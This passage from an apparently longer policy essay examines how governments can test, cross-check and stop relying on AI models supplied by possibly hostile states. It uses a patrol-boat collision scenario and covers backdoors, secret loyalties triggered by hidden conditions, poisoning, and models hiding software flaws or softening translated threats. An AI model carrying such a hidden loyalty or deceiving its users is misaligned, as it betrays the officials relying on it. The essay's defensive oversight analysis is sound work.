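| Nobody trained it to favour the supplier | Training data and records | Records that the supplier has withheld or edited |

A state with a downloaded copy can be nearly certain about the fingerprints and fairly confident about the test treaties. It will have only partial evidence about the real treaty and usually none about the training.

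*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a decision-maker list everything she does not understand and note beside each item whether her decision depends on it. A minister who can't explain how a fingerprint works can still rely on a match. But if she doesn't know whether the real draft could trigger different behaviour, and her decision depends on the answer, she has to find out, rely on someone she has good reason to trust, or not go ahead.

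### One collision at sea, three uses

The importance of an unresolved defeater depends on how the state uses the model. Suppose a small coastal state runs the supplier's model offline, and one of its patrol boats collides at night with one from the supplier's country. Officials could use the model to translate the supplier government's diplomatic note, to review the software that tracks ships along the coast, or to advise on sending a warship.

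| Use | Harm from a disloyal answer | Evidence required | Who may overrule the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating the note | Officials miss a threat | Good results on old notes; a human check of the key sentences | Any official who reads both languages |
| Reviewing the tracking software | A flaw that the supplier's navy can exploit stays in place | Good results on planted flaws; a separate review by engineers | The engineer responsible for the software |
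| Advising on the warship | A needless war, or a needless retreat | Everything in the previous table, including the training records | The minister and military staff, without having to give reasons |

If a diplomatic note contains a threat of "all necessary measures" and the model translates this as "appropriate steps", an official who knows the language can correct it in a minute. Few sentences in such a note contain threats, so checking them all takes little time. A ministry where nobody reads the language can't do this, and should demand much stronger evidence before using the model for the same task.

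When a model reviews software, the danger is that it will not report a vulnerability. The state can adopt a rule that the model may add items to the engineers' list of possible flaws but may never approve a program. A disloyal model could then waste the engineers' time but could not approve a vulnerable system. The rule works only if the engineers review the code as carefully as they would without the model, which is hard to keep up after months of good reports.

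The minister may have to decide about the warship within hours, there are few past crises to compare this one with, and the supplier's government is the opponent. No state could currently assemble the required evidence for a rival's model, so she should give the model's recommendation no weight. Her staff could still ask it which maritime agreements apply and check its answers. They should write their own assessment before they read anything it produces. If they had to rebut its recommendation before overruling it, tired staff would often fail to do so when the recommendation was persuasive.

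The *AI Integrity* report grades protection in another way. Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to write voluntary security standards for AI developers at three levels, according to the attacker each should withstand:

- about ten people with up to $1 million
- about 100 people working for a year with up to $10 million
- 1,000 people working for several years with close to $1 billion

Banerjee and Aarne also recommend government exercises in which experts try to break into developers' systems and poison their models, a centre for sharing threat intelligence, and new research programmes. These measures would mostly protect American models from outsiders. A receiving state could use the three levels to decide how determined an opponent its evidence must withstand. It could apply the lowest level to routine translation and the highest to use in a crisis. But the attackers Banerjee and Aarne describe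 often have to get past the developer's defences, while a hostile supplier already controls the training and could achieve a lot even with a small budget.

### Asking a second model

Banerjee and Aarne also suggest buying AI systems from several developers, so that officials can use one to check another. How much this helps depends on how independent the models' mistakes are. If each model misses 10% of treaty flaws and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of flaws will get past both. But if a shared source of error makes both miss the same 8% of flaws, at least 8% will get past both.

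Models can share weights even when their makers are in different countries. In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied 46 models that the American company NVIDIA had released under the name Nemotron, including 27 built on the weights of Alibaba's Qwen. They compared how models responded to fixed inputs and found the 100 most similar models to each Nemotron model in a catalogue of 1,159. For the Nemotron models built on Qwen, 28% of these similar models were Qwen models, compared with 15% of the whole catalogue. For those NVIDIA had built on its own weights, the share was 20%, still above the catalogue's 15%, possibly because NVIDIA has also used Qwen models to generate training data. Chang and colleagues caution that similarity does not prove descent.

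Cisco, which took part in the study, offers a free tool for checking whether two models have a common origin. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) explains that the tool examines the models' design, how they split text, and their weights. The tool therefore can't settle whether an open-weight model is related to one whose maker keeps the weights private.

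A shared base model deserves particular suspicion. Banerjee and Aarne describe research in which one model passed a trait to another through seemingly unrelated training data, but only when both models came from the same base.

Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable 5. If he is right, a ministry cannot use Fable as a fully independent check on Kimi.

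Even models with no such connection learn from much of the same public text. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. The most likely reason is that much of the Chinese text they learned from was written under censorship. A ministry that asked Claude and DeepSeek a question only in Chinese might mistake their agreement for confirmation.

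Disagreement between two models is more useful than agreement, because officials can often settle it by reading the draft. The best second opinion comes from a model whose supplier would gain from the opposite mistake. If one side to a treaty supplies the adviser and the other supplies the checker, both models may be disloyal, but they are less likely to hide the same clause.

### Bans by origin and tests for everyone

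Governments disagree about whether a model's country of origin should be enough to exclude it. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August 2026 article by a former State Department official, proposes that the United States test Chinese models and publish the results, turn the tests into standards for models from any country, and then restrict the models that fail. NIST would issue the standards as voluntary guidance, which government contracts could later make compulsory, as they did with NIST's rules for protecting sensitive information. The article estimates that regular testing by CAISI would cost $60 million a year.

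The article lists backdoors among what tests can measure and treats any model that passes the standards as safe. This goes too far, because a model could have what Lamerton and Roger call a secret loyalty, and testers would have to guess the private condition that activates it. The article also predicts that no Chinese model would come close to passing, although GLM-5.2 had already withstood all of CAISI's publicly known hijacking attacks.

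Supporters of a ban can point to the 2024 American ban on antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. The Commerce Department reasoned that Kaspersky's access to customers' computers was too dangerous, however well the product worked, because Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services. This argument still applies when tests find no backdoor. It is stronger against a model running on the supplier's servers than against an offline copy, because the supplier could have tampered with the copy only before release.

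A ban also has to define what it covers. A ban on models from Chinese publishers would miss NVIDIA's Nemotron models built on Qwen, while a ban on everything descended from Chinese weights would include some of NVIDIA's products. Chang and colleagues propose a "model bill of materials", a list of the models and data that went into each release, backed by technical checks. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October 2026, the United States had not imposed a general ban on these models and was relying on narrower measures, including limits on government purchases.

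A receiving state could give every model the same tests and adopt a conflict-of-interest rule that no ministry may take a model's advice on a dispute to which the supplier's government is a party. The coastal state would exclude the rival's model from its decision about the warship, and an American model from advice on a tariff dispute with Washington. This rule would be easier to defend than a ban on one country's models, and it would also cover friendly suppliers, whose interests sometimes differ from the state's. It would not protect the state from a supplier with a hidden interest in a dispute to which its government is not a party.

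### Public criteria and secret questions

Suppliers can prepare for test questions that are public, but keeping the questions secret makes it hard for outsiders to catch the testers' mistakes. An American executive order of June 2026 set up a classified assessment of how well AI models can hack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors because they don't depend on the developers' money. It also calls for public criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to new models.

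A government judging a rival's model could divide the material in a similar way. It could publish the claim, the pass mark and the defeaters it considered, keep the questions secret, and let an outside body with security clearance mark the answers. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the question file before the test, so that once it retired and released the questions, anyone could confirm that it had not changed them to suit the result.

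Banerjee and Aarne would classify the results of their proposed exercises, so that attackers couldn't use them as a guide, and share only anonymised lessons. That is sensible for weaknesses in a company's defences, but if an open-weight model has a backdoor, every other government that downloaded the file has it too and can't protect itself until someone tells it.

Publishing test results also takes political will. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former State Department official, says that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the Commerce Department then withheld the results for months.

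### States with few experts

Most governments can't staff a testing institute, so they will have to rely on other people's work. Barrett and colleagues call this warranted deference. The person deciding should understand what the analysis contributes to the case and be able to explain why she trusts those who did it, but she need not be able to reproduce it. American testing, for example, isn't enough if the testers never looked for bias in the system's advice or if they want to sell a competing model.

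Smaller states can use digital fingerprints to confirm that they hold the same file that a foreign laboratory tested. The United States and nine other governments already share testing methods through an international network, and *Test, Standardize, Restrict* recommends that close allies regularly conduct joint assessments. A state outside that group might still want a second assessment from testers with different interests.

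Developers could also help by providing a safety case for the model itself. Barrett and colleagues found that organisations using advanced models would benefit from having such a case to build their own on, but that developers do not currently provide one. A government would need to treat a hostile supplier's case with the same suspicion as the manufacturer's case for the Nimrod.

Foreign testers are unlikely to ask about a small state's border or fishing rights, or to test in its language. The state's diplomats can write those questions, since they need to understand the dispute but not how a model works. A ministry with two technical experts and ten diplomats should probably have the experts read other laboratories' reports and the diplomats write imaginary treaties to test the system with.

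The state should also find out whether its officials can overrule the model in practice. Barrett and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers plausible but flawed AI output to see whether they notice, though they have not yet tried their tests on real decision-makers. A ministry could do this in an afternoon by removing an important clause from a brief the model wrote. If nobody notices, the ministry doesn't have the staff to supervise the model on that subject, even if its rules require human control.

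### When to stop relying on a system

The RAF's Nimrod aircraft leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and Charles Haddon-Cave's review found that people came to treat the leaks as normal. Officials who use a model every day could get used to its small errors in the same way. They can guard against this by deciding in advance how many errors would make them stop using the model.

A receiving government could record every serious error an AI adviser makes and note whether it helped the supplier or the government. If errors are equally likely to help either side, the chance that at least nine out of ten help the supplier is about 1%. A ministry could suspend the model for that kind of advice whenever at least nine of its last ten errors helped the supplier. Checking after every new error would raise the chance of a false alarm above 1%, but each false alarm would require only a review.

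Other events should lead the state to reassess whether to rely on the model, even if its advice still looks good. They include a new version of the weights, a backdoor that anyone finds in the same release, evidence that the supplier has seen the test questions, and a new dispute with the supplier's government. Each removes part of the justification for relying on the model, so the state does not have to prove sabotage before it stops using it. The state does need staff who can still do the work or another system that has already passed the tests. Otherwise, it will be tempted to explain the warning away.

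If the supplier releases a corrected model, the officials have to start again. A correction can bring new faults, as Huawei's broadband patch did, and changes in a retrained model are much harder to see. The officials would also need to write new treaties for the test, because the supplier may have learned what was in the old ones from their complaint.
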